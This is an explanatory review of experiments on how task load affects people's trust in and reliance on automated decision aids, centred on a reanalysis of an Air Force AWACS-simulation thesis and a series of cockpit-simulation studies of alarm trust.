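# How task load changes trust in automated decision aids, reliance on them, and the detection of deception and errors

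## Decision aids, task load and trust: the terms

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation, a classification or an alarm and leaves the decision to that person. Pilots, surgeons and control-room operators use these aids, often while doing several other things. When an aid is wrong, as sometimes happens, they may accept its advice, check it or set the aid aside. Most of the research on these responses comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. A smaller part comes from research on lying, because people can also give wrong information to mislead.

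*Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002) reports a laboratory experiment with a scenario set on board an E-3 AWACS, a US Air Force radar aircraft. A weapons director sends friendly aircraft against incoming threats, and a program on her console recommends which aircraft to send where. She can accept a recommendation with a click or direct the aircraft by hand. In her briefing, she learns that the system went down briefly and is running again, that someone seems to have attacked it through the link that carries its data and sensor readings, and that tests show the recommendations to be about 15% less reliable. The display of aircraft positions appears to work correctly. Then enemy aircraft come in and a recommendation appears. Daly invented the attack for the briefing, and no one had tampered with the software.

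Suppose the aid is now right in 85 cases out of 100, a share called its reliability. The director knows roughly how reliable the aid is, but not which recommendations are wrong. She can verify a recommendation by comparing it with the positions on her display before she acts, but verification takes time she may need for other aircraft. Accepting a recommendation without checking it is over-reliance if checking, or working by hand, would have given a better expected result. Rejecting or ignoring the aid is under-reliance if relying on it would have given a better expected result. One accepted recommendation that turns out badly does not show over-reliance, because whether a check was worth making depends on how often the aid errs, how serious an error would be and how much time the check takes.

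### Task load and mental workload

Task load is the demand on the director: how many aircraft she must handle, how hard the cases are, and how long she has. Mental workload is the effort she experiences or shows in meeting that demand. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the cost to the operator of reaching a particular level of performance, and they distinguish the workload a situation imposes from the workload a person experiences. The two can differ considerably. The same screen takes a novice more effort than a practised director, and people who feel overloaded may drop tasks or hurry their responses even when the objective demand is low.

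The literature uses these terms loosely. Hart and Staveland's "Task Load Index" measures workload. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), a paper on how researchers now use the index, describes task load itself as highly subjective. Daly defines task load as a person's level of workload but then counts friendly and enemy aircraft, which is task load in the sense used here.

Experimenters raise task load in three main ways. The most common is to give people more to do at once, either by adding objects to one task, such as more aircraft, or by adding more tasks. Much of this research uses the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), which originated at NASA. It is a simulated cockpit in which a person monitors system displays, handles communications, tracks a moving target and manages resources such as fuel at the same time. Automation can take over some of these tasks, and the experimenter sets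 how demanding each task is and how often the automation works properly.

Another way to raise task load is to make the cases harder. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while an aid diagnosed its faults. To verify most diagnoses, a student had to call up two to four readings, depending on the complexity of the fault, and each reading stayed visible for only ten seconds. A harder fault therefore took more work both to diagnose unaided and to verify the aid's diagnosis, so it is not obvious whether difficulty should make people rely on the aid more or less.

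The remaining way to raise task load is to cut the time available. Time pressure can also enter a design by accident. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar simulation in which people spent more time cross-checking the most highly automated aid, which would carry out its plan unless they vetoed it. People had a fixed interval in which to veto the plan, and the other conditions had no such limit. Manzey and colleagues consider the result hard to interpret because time pressure differed along with the level of automation.

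A study that reports an effect of "high load" may have given participants a second task that drew their eyes away from the aid, a fault that took four readings to confirm, or too little time to confirm a fault. These situations may affect checking differently.

To find out how much workload a given load produced, researchers mostly ask. The NASA-TLX has six rating scales. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) quotes the developers' division of them: mental, physical and temporal demand concern what the task imposes, while effort, frustration and performance concern the person's dealings with the task. In the full version each person also goes through all fifteen pairs of scales and picks the member of each pair that matters more to his or her own idea of workload. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is

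overall workload = (sum of weight × rating over the six scales) / 15.

A temporal-demand rating of 80 adds about 27 points to a person's overall score if they gave that scale the maximum weight of 5, and about 5 points if they gave it a weight of 1. Many researchers skip the weights and average the raw ratings. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the two versions. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and Hart concluded that users can choose either.

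Workload ratings may not match performance, since a person can do a hard task well through effort nobody could sustain. Ratings can also be high when a task looks easy. Hart cites work on vigilance, the long watch for rare events, in which people report very high workload because the job is boring. Monitoring an aid that is nearly always right is a job of that sort. No one has established a "redline", a score above which workload is too high across different tasks.

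A second task can measure load without relying on introspection. The person does a simple task alongside the main job, and a decline on the simple task indicates that the main job has left less spare capacity. In the life-support simulation, the students had to record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds. The second task also adds load, so the same task is often used both to raise load and to measure it. Physiological recordings (pupil size, heart activity, brain activity) avoid this problem, but they respond to arousal in general, which stress produces as readily as mental effort does. Hart found such recordings in only 6% of the studies she reviewed.

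### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Most later work on automation adopts this definition, and researchers measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output instead of doing or checking the work oneself.

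Lee and See treat trust as part of a sequence they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. The weapons director believes that the aid is right about 85% of the time, feels uneasy about it, and intends to check every recommendation. When six bombers appear together, she accepts everything on the screen, though her trust may not have changed. Lee and See also mention the reverse case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

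Other authors define trust as an intention, which comes later in the sequence. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition comes from research on organisations, define it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, connects the two definitions by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. For research on load, defining trust as an attitude is more useful. If an experimenter infers trust from use, anything that makes a busy person press "accept" will look like a rise in trust. Lee and See give this as a reason to keep the terms separate, and they name workload among the other influences on behaviour.

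Recent data suggest that trust and reliance differ in practice as well as in definition. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators completed four MATB trials. Neither their general readiness to trust automation nor their trust in this automation after each trial predicted how long they left it switched on. The result shows that trust scores are a poor stand-in for reliance, but the two may still be related, since a study this small can easily miss a modest relationship.

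Lee and See also define terms for how well trust matches an aid. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the aid can do; trust above that level is overtrust and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with capability. A director who trusts an aid at 60% and an aid at 95% about equally has poor resolution, even if her trust is right for one of them. Specificity is whether a person trusts the particular part of a system that deserves it. The director at the attacked console needs specificity because she has reason to doubt the recommendations and little reason to doubt the display.

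"Reliance" has a narrower meaning in research on alarms. Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, and Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define them in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Compliance is the tendency to act when the alert calls for action, and reliance is the tendency to hold back as long as no alert comes. Someone can show much of one and little of the other, as when an operator who gets many false alarms no longer acts on every alert but may still assume that no alert means no danger. Ranes and colleagues instead define compliance as switching on the automation after a prompt, delegation as switching it on unprompted, and reliance as the time it stays on. Below, "reliance" has the broad sense unless noted otherwise.

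### Errors of omission and commission

A commission error is following wrong advice. For example, the aid recommends sending two fighters north when the threat is in the south, and the director sends them north. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out. For example, a bomber crosses the screen, no recommendation appears, and the director does nothing. People also miss problems without an aid, so attributing an omission to the aid requires a comparison with unaided performance. *Automation*, a study that compared performance on identical events with and without a decision aid, found that omission errors arose from having the aid and not from general complacency. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly.

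Complacency and automation bias are two tendencies behind such errors. Complacency is checking an aid less often than its error rate warrants. A missed error does not prove complacency, because a person who checks a reliable aid at a sensible rate will still miss some of its errors. Ranes and colleagues use the word to mean too much trust in a system, which is an attitude rather than a way of behaving. Automation bias is the tendency to base a decision on the aid's advice instead of examining the available information thoroughly.

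Researchers disagree about how automation bias and complacency relate. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish them by how the aid fails. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, and missing advice exposes complacency. Manzey and colleagues distinguish them by what the person does, and find that much of what is called automation bias is complacency. In the earlier experiments they review, most people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not checked every reading needed to test it, and only a minority had checked them all and followed the aid anyway. Their own experiments suggest that some of this minority discounted the contrary evidence, while others looked at it without taking it in. The distinction matters in practice under load, because more time would help someone who never opened the readings but may do little for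 someone who opened them and sided with the aid.

### Signal detection

Signal detection theory measures how well the director detects wrong recommendations by counting her answers to both the wrong and the sound ones. Her answers to the wrong ones alone are not enough, because someone who rejects every recommendation catches all the wrong ones. In the invented example below, the director judges 200 recommendations from an aid that is 85% reliable, so 30 are wrong.

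| | She judges it wrong | She judges it sound |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is wrong (30) | 18 hits | 12 misses |
| Recommendation is sound (170) | 17 false alarms | 153 correct rejections |

Her hit rate H is 18/30, or 0.60, and her false-alarm rate F is 17/170, or 0.10. The theory assumes that each recommendation gives her some impression of wrongness, that these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for sound recommendations and one for wrong ones, and that she answers "wrong" whenever the impression passes a threshold. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.60) = 0.25 and z(0.10) = −1.28. Two quantities follow:

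sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53

response bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (0.25 − 1.28) = 0.51

Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves. When it is zero, she cannot tell wrong recommendations from sound ones. Response bias, measured by c, is the position of her threshold. A positive c here means she is reluctant to call a recommendation wrong.

If the task load rises, her hits might fall from 18 to 12. If her false alarms also fall, from 17 to 6, then d′ is 1.55 and c is 1.03, so she discriminates as well as before but is less willing to object. If her false alarms instead rise to 37, then d′ drops to 0.53 while c stays at 0.52, so she has lost most of her ability to tell the cases apart. These outcomes need different remedies, but readers cannot distinguish them if a study reports only the share of errors caught.

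The same table also applies to an aid that raises alarms. Its designer sets the threshold for an alarm. For a given sensitivity, an aid with a lower threshold catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms.

### Where the wrong information comes from

An aid can err by itself, as when a sensor fails or a case arises that the designers did not foresee. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An operator with enough experience and feedback can learn how often errors of this sort occur.

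Someone can also falsify the data or tamper with the aid, as in the director's briefing. With false data, an aid may work exactly as designed and still give wrong advice. A tested reliability of 85% is also less informative under attack, because an attacker who can choose where the 15% of errors fall will put them in the recommendations that matter most. Verification helps only if the attacker has not reached the source that the operator checks against. The director can check against her display because the attack seems not to have reached it.

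A person can also lie to the operator, either directly or through a machine. In *Task performance under deceptive conditions*, Biros, Hass and colleagues put 108 people into teams of three for a military scenario, gave the members of each team similar instructions but different goals, and studied how warnings about deception affected what they perceived. Unlike a faulty sensor, a liar can adapt to the listener's questions. Listeners also tend to judge messages true more often than the evidence warrants. This truth bias is a response bias as defined in the table above. The boundary between lies and falsified data is not sharp. A false position report that a colleague gives over the radio is a lie, but it becomes false data once somebody types it into the system that feeds the aid.

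## The Air Force experiment on task load and a suspect aid

Daly, a captain in the US Air Force, wrote his thesis to find out what people do when they have reason to distrust an aid but are too busy to manage easily without it. Earlier studies had found that people use automation more when they trust it more. Daly expected task load to weaken that connection, because busy people might keep up by accepting recommendations they doubted. He had found a hint of this in an earlier thesis by Gregory Fields (2001), whose participants said they had been too busy to contact someone who could verify suspect information, or had forgotten that they could.

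The experiment very probably became a journal article. RePEc, an online index of economics research, lists "The Influence of Task Load and Automation Trust on Deception Detection", by David Biros, Mark Daly and Gregg Gunsch, in the March 2004 issue of *Group Decision and Negotiation*. Biros supervised the thesis and Gunsch sat on its committee. The thesis title describes the subject as using automation "in an uncertain environment", while the article title describes it as detecting deception.

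### The set-up

Forty people took part. Most were graduate students at the Air Force Institute of Technology, with ranks from second lieutenant to major, and seven were students in a university officer-training programme. None had experience of a weapons director's duties. Daly told them they were trying out new software for the AWACS aircraft and revealed the real purpose only at the end.

The participants used a training simulator for weapons directors. In the scenario, extremists had seized the island of Gozo and its air bases, and the participants had to defend Malta against aircraft from there. A participant could check a running score at any time, which was the weighted value of enemy forces destroyed minus the weighted value of the participant's own losses.

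To direct an aircraft by hand, a participant had to position the mouse on the map and click at least three times. Accepting a recommendation took one left click. A menu item let participants accept all the recommendations on the screen at once, so a single click could replace a long series of manual orders. Right-clicking a recommendation showed the reasoning behind it, which gave participants one way to verify it. But each recommendation stayed active for only a few seconds, so a participant who stopped to read the reasoning could lose the chance to accept it.

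Each session lasted about two hours. Participants practised for 15 minutes without the aid's recommendations and another 15 with them. In the training slides, they read that the aid offered the "best" targeting option, that AWACS weapons directors had helped to design it, and that novices who used it scored as well as experienced directors. They then filled in a trust questionnaire, read a briefing, played the main scenario and filled in the questionnaire again.

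Daly varied the briefing and the task load, and put ten people in each of the four combinations. Half of the participants read only that all systems were up and running. The other half read the warning about an attack on the system. Daly's design chart lists the aid's reliability as 100% for the unwarned groups and 85% for the warned ones, but no participant received either figure. The warning gave a 15% decrease but no starting level, so a reader would arrive at 85% only by assuming that the aid had been perfect before. The warned groups also read that the enemy had trained in information warfare and had probably bought advanced hacking equipment. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of the lower reliability, the hostile cause and the capable opponent.

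Daly raised task load by giving participants more aircraft of their own and sending more enemy aircraft against them, which by his estimate increased the load about 2.5 times. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 people in the low-load groups described their workload as low, and 17 of the 20 in the high-load groups described it as high. The simulator's own load measure averaged about three times as high in the high-load groups. Within those groups, it was also higher for warned participants (0.32) than for unwarned ones (0.26), possibly because warned participants directed more aircraft by hand. If so, the measure reflects both the load Daly assigned and how participants chose to work.

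The trust score is the average of seven items, each rated from 1 (disagree very strongly) to 6 (agree very strongly) with no neutral option. Daly's measure of automation use is the number of recommendations a participant accepted divided by the number the software issued. This is reliance in the broad sense, but a recommendation that a participant considered and rejected counts the same as one that expired before the participant got to it.

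### Load changed use and left trust alone

| Task load | Briefing | Trust before | Trust after | Share of advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No warning | 4.99 | 4.72 | 0.82 |
| Low | Warning | 5.29 | 3.54 | 0.42 |
| High | No warning | 5.00 | 4.90 | 0.84 |
| High | Warning | 4.93 | 3.38 | 0.62 |

All four groups started with high trust, and the small initial differences between them were well within what chance would produce. The warning then lowered trust by more than a point and a half. Afterwards, every warned participant confirmed that the scenario had indicated information warfare, and no unwarned participant did.

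Task load had almost no effect on trust. Averaged over the two briefings, trust after the scenario was 4.13 at low load and 4.14 at high load. With 20 people in each group, a small true effect of up to about 0.4 points in either direction remains possible.

Among warned participants, acceptance rose from 0.42 at the lower load to 0.62 at the higher load, although their trust was no higher. Acceptance among unwarned participants was about the same at both loads. Daly compared all six pairs of groups with Tukey's method, which requires a larger difference for statistical significance because it allows for the number of comparisons. The two warned groups differed by 0.199, more than the required 0.175.

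Daly suggests that the busier participants lost track of the situation, stopped attending to the signs of an attack and fell back on the quicker method. The data give this account little support. The busy participants still reported low trust afterwards, and all of them remembered the warning when Daly asked, though they may not have had it in mind during the scenario. A simpler explanation is the effort of giving orders individually. Three clicks and a mouse movement per order are tolerable with a few aircraft but burdensome with two and a half times as many, while one click on the menu item accepts more advice when more recommendations are on the screen. If so, the busy participants doubted the aid as much as the others did but found it harder to act on their doubts. Daly could have learned more from the simulator's log, which recorded whether people accepted recommendations singly or in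 groups, but he reports only the overall share. He also does not report how often anyone opened the reasoning behind a recommendation, so the experiment provides no measure of verification.

### Testing the claim of moderation

Daly concludes that task load moderates the relationship between trust and use, meaning that use depends less on trust when load is high. He reasons that since trust and use go together, groups with equal trust should show equal use. The two unwarned groups do, but the two warned groups do not, so he infers that load must have altered the relationship.

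Daly never tests whether the effect of load differed between warned and unwarned participants. The effect was statistically significant among warned participants and non-significant among unwarned ones, but two effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold without differing reliably. Supporting the claim requires a test of whether the warning reduced acceptance by less at high load than at low load. The thesis contains the numbers for this test, but the calculation below is this report's own.

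effect of the warning at low load = 0.8240 − 0.4182 = 0.4058

effect of the warning at high load = 0.8412 − 0.6176 = 0.2236

interaction contrast = 0.4058 − 0.2236 = 0.1822

The contrast combines four group means, each based on ten people. Daly's analysis of variance puts the variance among people within a group at 0.02118, so

standard error = √(4 × 0.02118 / 10) = 0.092

t = 0.1822 / 0.092 = 1.98, with 36 degrees of freedom, and p ≈ 0.055.

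The best estimate is that high load removed nearly half of the warning's effect. However, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about −0.004 to 0.369, which barely includes zero, or no interaction.

This calculation treats the warning as a stand-in for low trust, but Daly's hypothesis is about trust itself. His appendix gives every participant's scores, which show how steeply acceptance rises with trust at each load (the arithmetic is again this reference's own). At low load, participants who scored one point higher on trust accepted about 0.21 more of the advice. At high load, they accepted about 0.11 more. The difference between these slopes favours Daly's hypothesis (t = 2.10, p ≈ 0.04). But the slopes mix warned and unwarned participants, and the warning could have reduced use by some route other than the trust score. Comparing participants only with others who read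 the same briefing gives slopes of 0.13 and 0.02, with a difference of t = 1.69 and p ≈ 0.10.

One participant in the warned, low-load group, who accepted none of the recommendations, also considerably affects the result. Rejecting them all is a legitimate response to the briefing and no reason to exclude this person, but without them the interaction contrast falls from 0.18 to 0.14 and p rises to about 0.10.

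The larger effect of load in the warned groups does not come merely from a ceiling on acceptance. Unwarned participants already accepted more than 80% of the advice, and several accepted all or nearly all of it, so load had little room to push them higher. Converting the group averages to odds, which have no upper limit, removes much of this problem. High load multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.1 in the unwarned groups and by about 2.2 in the warned groups.

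Overall, the data suggest moderation, but the experiment was too small to establish it. With ten people per group, an interaction would have to be about 0.26 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is larger than the whole effect of load on the warned participants. Daly acknowledges the small sample but argues that it makes the significant findings more valuable. The usual worry, however, is that significant effects in small samples tend to be overestimates.

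### How closely trust and use went together

Across all 40 participants, Daly finds a correlation of 0.68 between trust after the scenario and the share of advice accepted. He takes this as support for the older finding that people use what they trust. But much of the correlation comes from the warning. Unwarned participants were high on both measures and warned participants were lower on both, which would produce a strong correlation even if trust and use were unrelated within each group.

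The scores in Daly's appendix make it possible to calculate the correlation separately for each group:

| Group | Correlation of trust and use |
|---|---|
| Low load, no warning | 0.67 |
| Low load, warning | 0.67 |
| High load, no warning | −0.21 |
| High load, warning | 0.43 |
| Average relationship within groups | 0.45 |

The within-group correlation of 0.45 is clearly above zero, so among people with the same briefing and load, those who trusted the aid more tended to use it more. The separate correlations for the four groups are very imprecise. With ten people, a correlation of −0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.74 to 0.48. The lower correlations at high load fit Daly's hypothesis, but they are the same evidence as the slopes above in another form, so they don't add further support.

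The questionnaire may inflate even the 0.45. Three of its seven trust items ask whether the person was willing to accept the aid's recommendations in risky, non-risky and uncertain situations, and another asks whether the aid influenced the person's decisions. These items nearly ask people to report their own reliance, and participants answered them just after the scenario in which Daly measured that reliance. In Lee and See's terms, the scale mixes an attitude with an intention and a memory of behaviour. This makes the result for load more striking, because the busy warned participants accepted 50% more advice than the others but still gave slightly lower ratings on a scale that partly asks about accepting advice.

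The same problem affects Daly's smaller claim that trust develops over time. Participants who found the aid more predictable also trusted it more, and Daly takes the rise in this correlation, from 0.48 before the scenario to 0.68 after it, as a sign of that development. But by the second measurement, the warning had led the two halves of the sample to rate the aid differently, which would strengthen the correlation even if trust had not developed over time.

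### No deception to detect

Daly planned to alter the information while people were using it, but his computers were not powerful enough to run the simulator in the mode this required, so he changed only the briefing.

Daly's experiment included no falsified advice, which is a serious gap for an article about detecting deception. Warned participants had no deception to catch or miss, so the experiment yields no hit rate or sensitivity. The change in acceptance might resemble a shift in response bias, with busy people less ready to treat advice as wrong, but this reading is doubtful because people may accept advice to save time even when they think it is wrong.

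The gap also limits what the experiment can show about errors. Daly warns that heavy load could lead people to make more commission errors when an aid is unreliable. That may well be true, but the experiment did not test it, because participants received no corrupted advice. Daly also does not report the simulator's scores, which would have shown whether the people who accepted more advice defended Malta better or worse. Since the aid was sound, the warned participants may have used it too little.

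Daly draws two military tactics from his results. The first is to make an enemy believe that someone has attacked his systems, so that he stops using aids that still work. The experiment supports this tactic directly, since a few sentences in a briefing cut the acceptance of sound advice by about half at low load and by about a quarter at high load. The second is to corrupt the enemy's aid and then overload its users so that they follow the bad advice. The experiment did not test whether people would follow corrupted advice or how soon they would notice it.

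The participants and the procedure also limit the findings. The participants had about half an hour of practice, and nearly all of them liked working with computers. An experienced weapons director can probably direct aircraft by hand faster and with more confidence, and might depend less on the menu item when busy. The assignment table follows a fixed cycle that puts three consecutive participants in one condition and the next three in another. Two or three people took part in each session, so in many sessions they probably shared a condition. If something about a session affected everyone present, the 40 participants' results are less independent than the statistical tests require.

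### What later citations leave out

The article is now known for a simpler finding, that higher workload went with more reliance on automation. Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016) cite it for that finding in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* and do not mention the warning. They use the citation to introduce their own experiment, in which an automated tool and a human adviser disagreed.

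If the article reports the thesis data, the statement is correct as an average. Over both briefings, acceptance was 0.11 higher at high load (t = 2.35, p ≈ 0.02, calculated for this report). But more than nine-tenths of that difference comes from the warned groups. Among unwarned participants the increase was 0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.15, so the experiment provides no good evidence that load makes people rely more on an aid they have no particular reason to doubt. Its evidence concerns people who had read that the aid was suspect. They could do the job without it by making extra clicks, and they did so less often when they had more aircraft to direct.

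## How task load changes stated trust

Daly's participants rated the suspect aid about the same whether they were busy or not. Several later experiments found that load lowers trust, but in one experiment it seemed to raise trust for half of the participants. Most of these studies record a single rating after many minutes of work, which doesn't show how participants arrived at it. Experiments that collect a rating after every piece of advice give a better idea of what load might change.

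### How trust moves from one result to the next

Trust usually rises a little when an aid is right and falls a good deal when it is wrong. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 study in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and rate their trust after each of 60 trials. Trust climbed slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply after each of its faults, on trials 26 and 40. Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as a function of trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and any pump fault.

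Yang and colleagues used a task in which the aid failed far more often and people answered before seeing its advice. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of the 40 trials that followed, participants saw two pictures and chose the one that had appeared before. An aid then recommended the left or the right picture, and participants made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and marked their trust in the aid on a line, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it erred. Since there were only two pictures, they could work out from the feedback on their final choice whether the aid and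 their first choice had been right.

| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Whether the aid was right affected trust most. When the participant's choices were the same, wrong advice lowered trust roughly three times as much as right advice raised it. The participant's results also mattered. Right advice raised trust more after a wrong first choice than after a right one (1.9 points versus 1.2), presumably because it supplied something the participant lacked. Wrong advice lowered trust more when participants gave up a correct answer to follow it than when they kept their own answer (5.0 versus 3.7), although the aid had made the same mistake.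 This last comparison is hard to interpret because participants decided for themselves whether to follow the advice. They may have followed it on the trials where they trusted the aid most and so had more trust to lose.

The size of these steps did not depend reliably on how good the aid was. But the less reliable aids produced more of the large drops, so trust after the last trial averaged 57, 74 and 82, from the least to the most reliable aid.

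Load could affect this process by changing what a person notices. Suppose that a result nobody notices leaves trust where it was. The average change per trial is then

change = (r × a × gain) − ((1 − r) × b × loss)

where r is the aid's reliability, a is the share of right recommendations that the person recognises as right, and b is the share of wrong ones that the person recognises as wrong. Simple averages of the rows above give a gain of about 1.6 and a loss of about 4.3. For someone who notices everything, gains and losses balance when the aid is right about 73% of the time.

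An aid that is right 70% of the time is therefore close to the balance point, and an attentive person's trust in it would fall by about 0.2 points per trial. Missing half of all the results would halve that fall. Missing half of the wrong recommendations, but none of the right ones, would turn it into a rise of about 0.5 points. Missing half of the right ones alone would increase the fall to about 0.7 points. A person too busy to watch the aid could end up trusting it either more or less than an attentive person would, depending on which results they miss.

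These figures come from one simple memory task in which load did not vary, so they only illustrate how load might act. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), published online in *Human Factors* in August, directly examines whether cognitive load affects only some of the pathways by which people update their trust in AI-assisted decisions. Its subtitle describes the findings as evidence for such selective effects. If load does weaken only some pathways, experiments that record only overall trust could easily give conflicting results about whether load raises or lowers it.

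### Trust in the simulated cockpit

Since 2018, a series of experiments with the MATB has measured trust at two levels of load. Yusuke Yamani, a psychologist at Old Dominion University, is an author of all of them, so they are not independent replications. Participants use a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of the screen while also watching four engine gauges. A warning light helps with the gauges and is right about 70% of the time. To raise the load, the experimenters make the target need correcting more often. Participants must do this extra tracking alone, whereas the extra aircraft in Daly's experiment added to the task that the aid helped with.

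In *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace*, Karpinsky, Chancey and colleagues (2018) found that people trusted the warning system less when the tracking task was harder, even though the system was no less reliable. Eye recordings showed that they also looked at the gauges less.

It is unclear whether load first lowers trust or first makes people look less at the gauges. Karpinsky and colleagues tested the first order, in which lower trust then makes people look less. Their analysis supported it in one experiment but not in a second. Later papers in the series mostly assume the second order, in which busy people look less, misjudge the warning system as a result and come to trust it less. Under both accounts, trust and looking should fall together.

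Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, suspected that participants had neglected the gauges because doing badly had no consequences. They recruited 40 people and analysed data from 38. Half read that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, though the researchers never enforced this. The threat worked: this group rated its risk at 44 on a scale from 5 to 60, and the other group rated its risk at 30. Everyone completed a 20-minute block at each load, with 14 true alarms and 6 false ones, and rated the system halfway through.

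Their questionnaire follows Lee and See in dividing trust by its grounds: performance (what the aid does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The clearest results are for trust based on performance, which five items measure on a scale from 5 to 60. Load made no difference to this score when averaged over everyone. But under high load, the score fell from 46.31 to 42.84 among people who had not read a threat and rose from 45.21 to 48.47 among people who had.

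Sato and colleagues report Bayes factors for these differences. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if an effect exists divided by their probability if it does not, so a value of 1 favours neither possibility and higher values favour the effect. The factor for the difference between the groups was 4.60, which is moderate evidence that the threat changed the effect of load. The rise in trust in one group had a factor of only 1.88 and the fall in the other had a factor of 0.75, so there is little evidence for either change on its own.

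Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) report this result backwards in the introduction to *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, writing that the 2019 study found that load lowered performance-based trust only when people perceived high risk. In the 2019 averages, trust fell in the low-risk group and rose in the high-risk group. The 2019 abstract gives the correct direction, but the 2019 paper's title states the increase more firmly than a factor of 1.88 allows.

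The title's "high-workload" is also doubtful. Participants rated their workload about the same under low and high task load (49.8 and 51.7 on a scale from 6 to 126), and the Bayes factor favoured no difference by about three to one. The harder tracking did make people look back from the gauges to the target more often.

In the 2022 experiment, the same change in tracking difficulty did raise rated workload, from 66 to 77. One likely reason is a third task, in which participants had to keep two fuel tanks topped up. Sato and colleagues analysed data from 34 people, who received 40 alarms per block, 12 of them false. They tested whether harder tracking lowers trust by leading people to prioritise tracking over the gauges. To control that priority, they gave each participant a tracking target based on performance in practice. One group had to track one standard deviation better than its practice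 average, while the other could track one standard deviation worse.

The paper calls the second instruction "equal priority". Sato's (2020) master's thesis on the same study, *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, describes it as an instruction to maximise performance on all the tasks. Judging by the targets, "relaxed tracking" is a better description. People in this group looked at the tracking display 27% of the time, compared with 51% in the group that put tracking first.

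Sato and colleagues predicted that load would lower trust in the group that put tracking first and leave it alone in the other. The opposite happened, as the performance scores from both experiments show:

| Experiment | Instruction | Trust at low load | Trust at high load | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, 2019 | No threat | 46.31 | 42.84 | −3.47 |
| Risk, 2019 | Repeat the session if performance is poor | 45.21 | 48.47 | +3.26 |
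| Priority, 2022 | Relaxed tracking | 45.53 | 40.41 | −5.12 |
| Priority, 2022 | Tracking first | 42.82 | 42.82 | 0.00 |

The fall in the relaxed group has a Bayes factor of 16.64, the strongest single result in the table. In the tracking-first group, the evidence favours no change by four to one. (The 2022 paper swaps its overall averages for high and low load. The group averages show that 41.62 belongs to high load and 44.18 to low load.) Trust in how the system works also fell under load, with a Bayes factor of 22.86, but with no clear difference between the groups, so putting tracking first preserved at most one kind of trust.

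The most recent experiment in the series replaced the fuel task with radio-style messages. Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024), in *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking*, varied how hard the tracking was and how many spoken messages interrupted it. Trust was again lower when tracking was harder. The number of interruptions made no difference to trust, which counts against the idea that anything that repeatedly draws people away from the gauges lowers their trust in the warning system.

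In this series, trust is usually slightly lower when tracking is harder. The exceptions are the group that faced a repeat session, whose performance-based trust rose, and the group that put tracking first, whose performance-based trust stayed level.

### Why the direction varies

Sato and colleagues suggest that trust usually falls under load because people see less of the system's behaviour and so underestimate it. In the priority experiment, the share of time that people spent looking at the gauges dropped from 13% to 11% under high load. But seeing less gives people no reason to underestimate the system rather than overestimate it. It should leave trust closer to where it started, and the reported results of these experiments include no trust rating from before participants had used the system. Less looking also doesn't readily explain why performance-based trust fell in only one group,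 since load reduced looking in both, with no clear difference between them.

Participants also saw most of the evidence they needed to judge whether alarms were justified. To answer a true alarm correctly, they had to find the out-of-range gauge and click on it, so they normally saw that the alarm was justified. In the priority experiment, they answered 91% of true alarms correctly under high load and 94% under low load.

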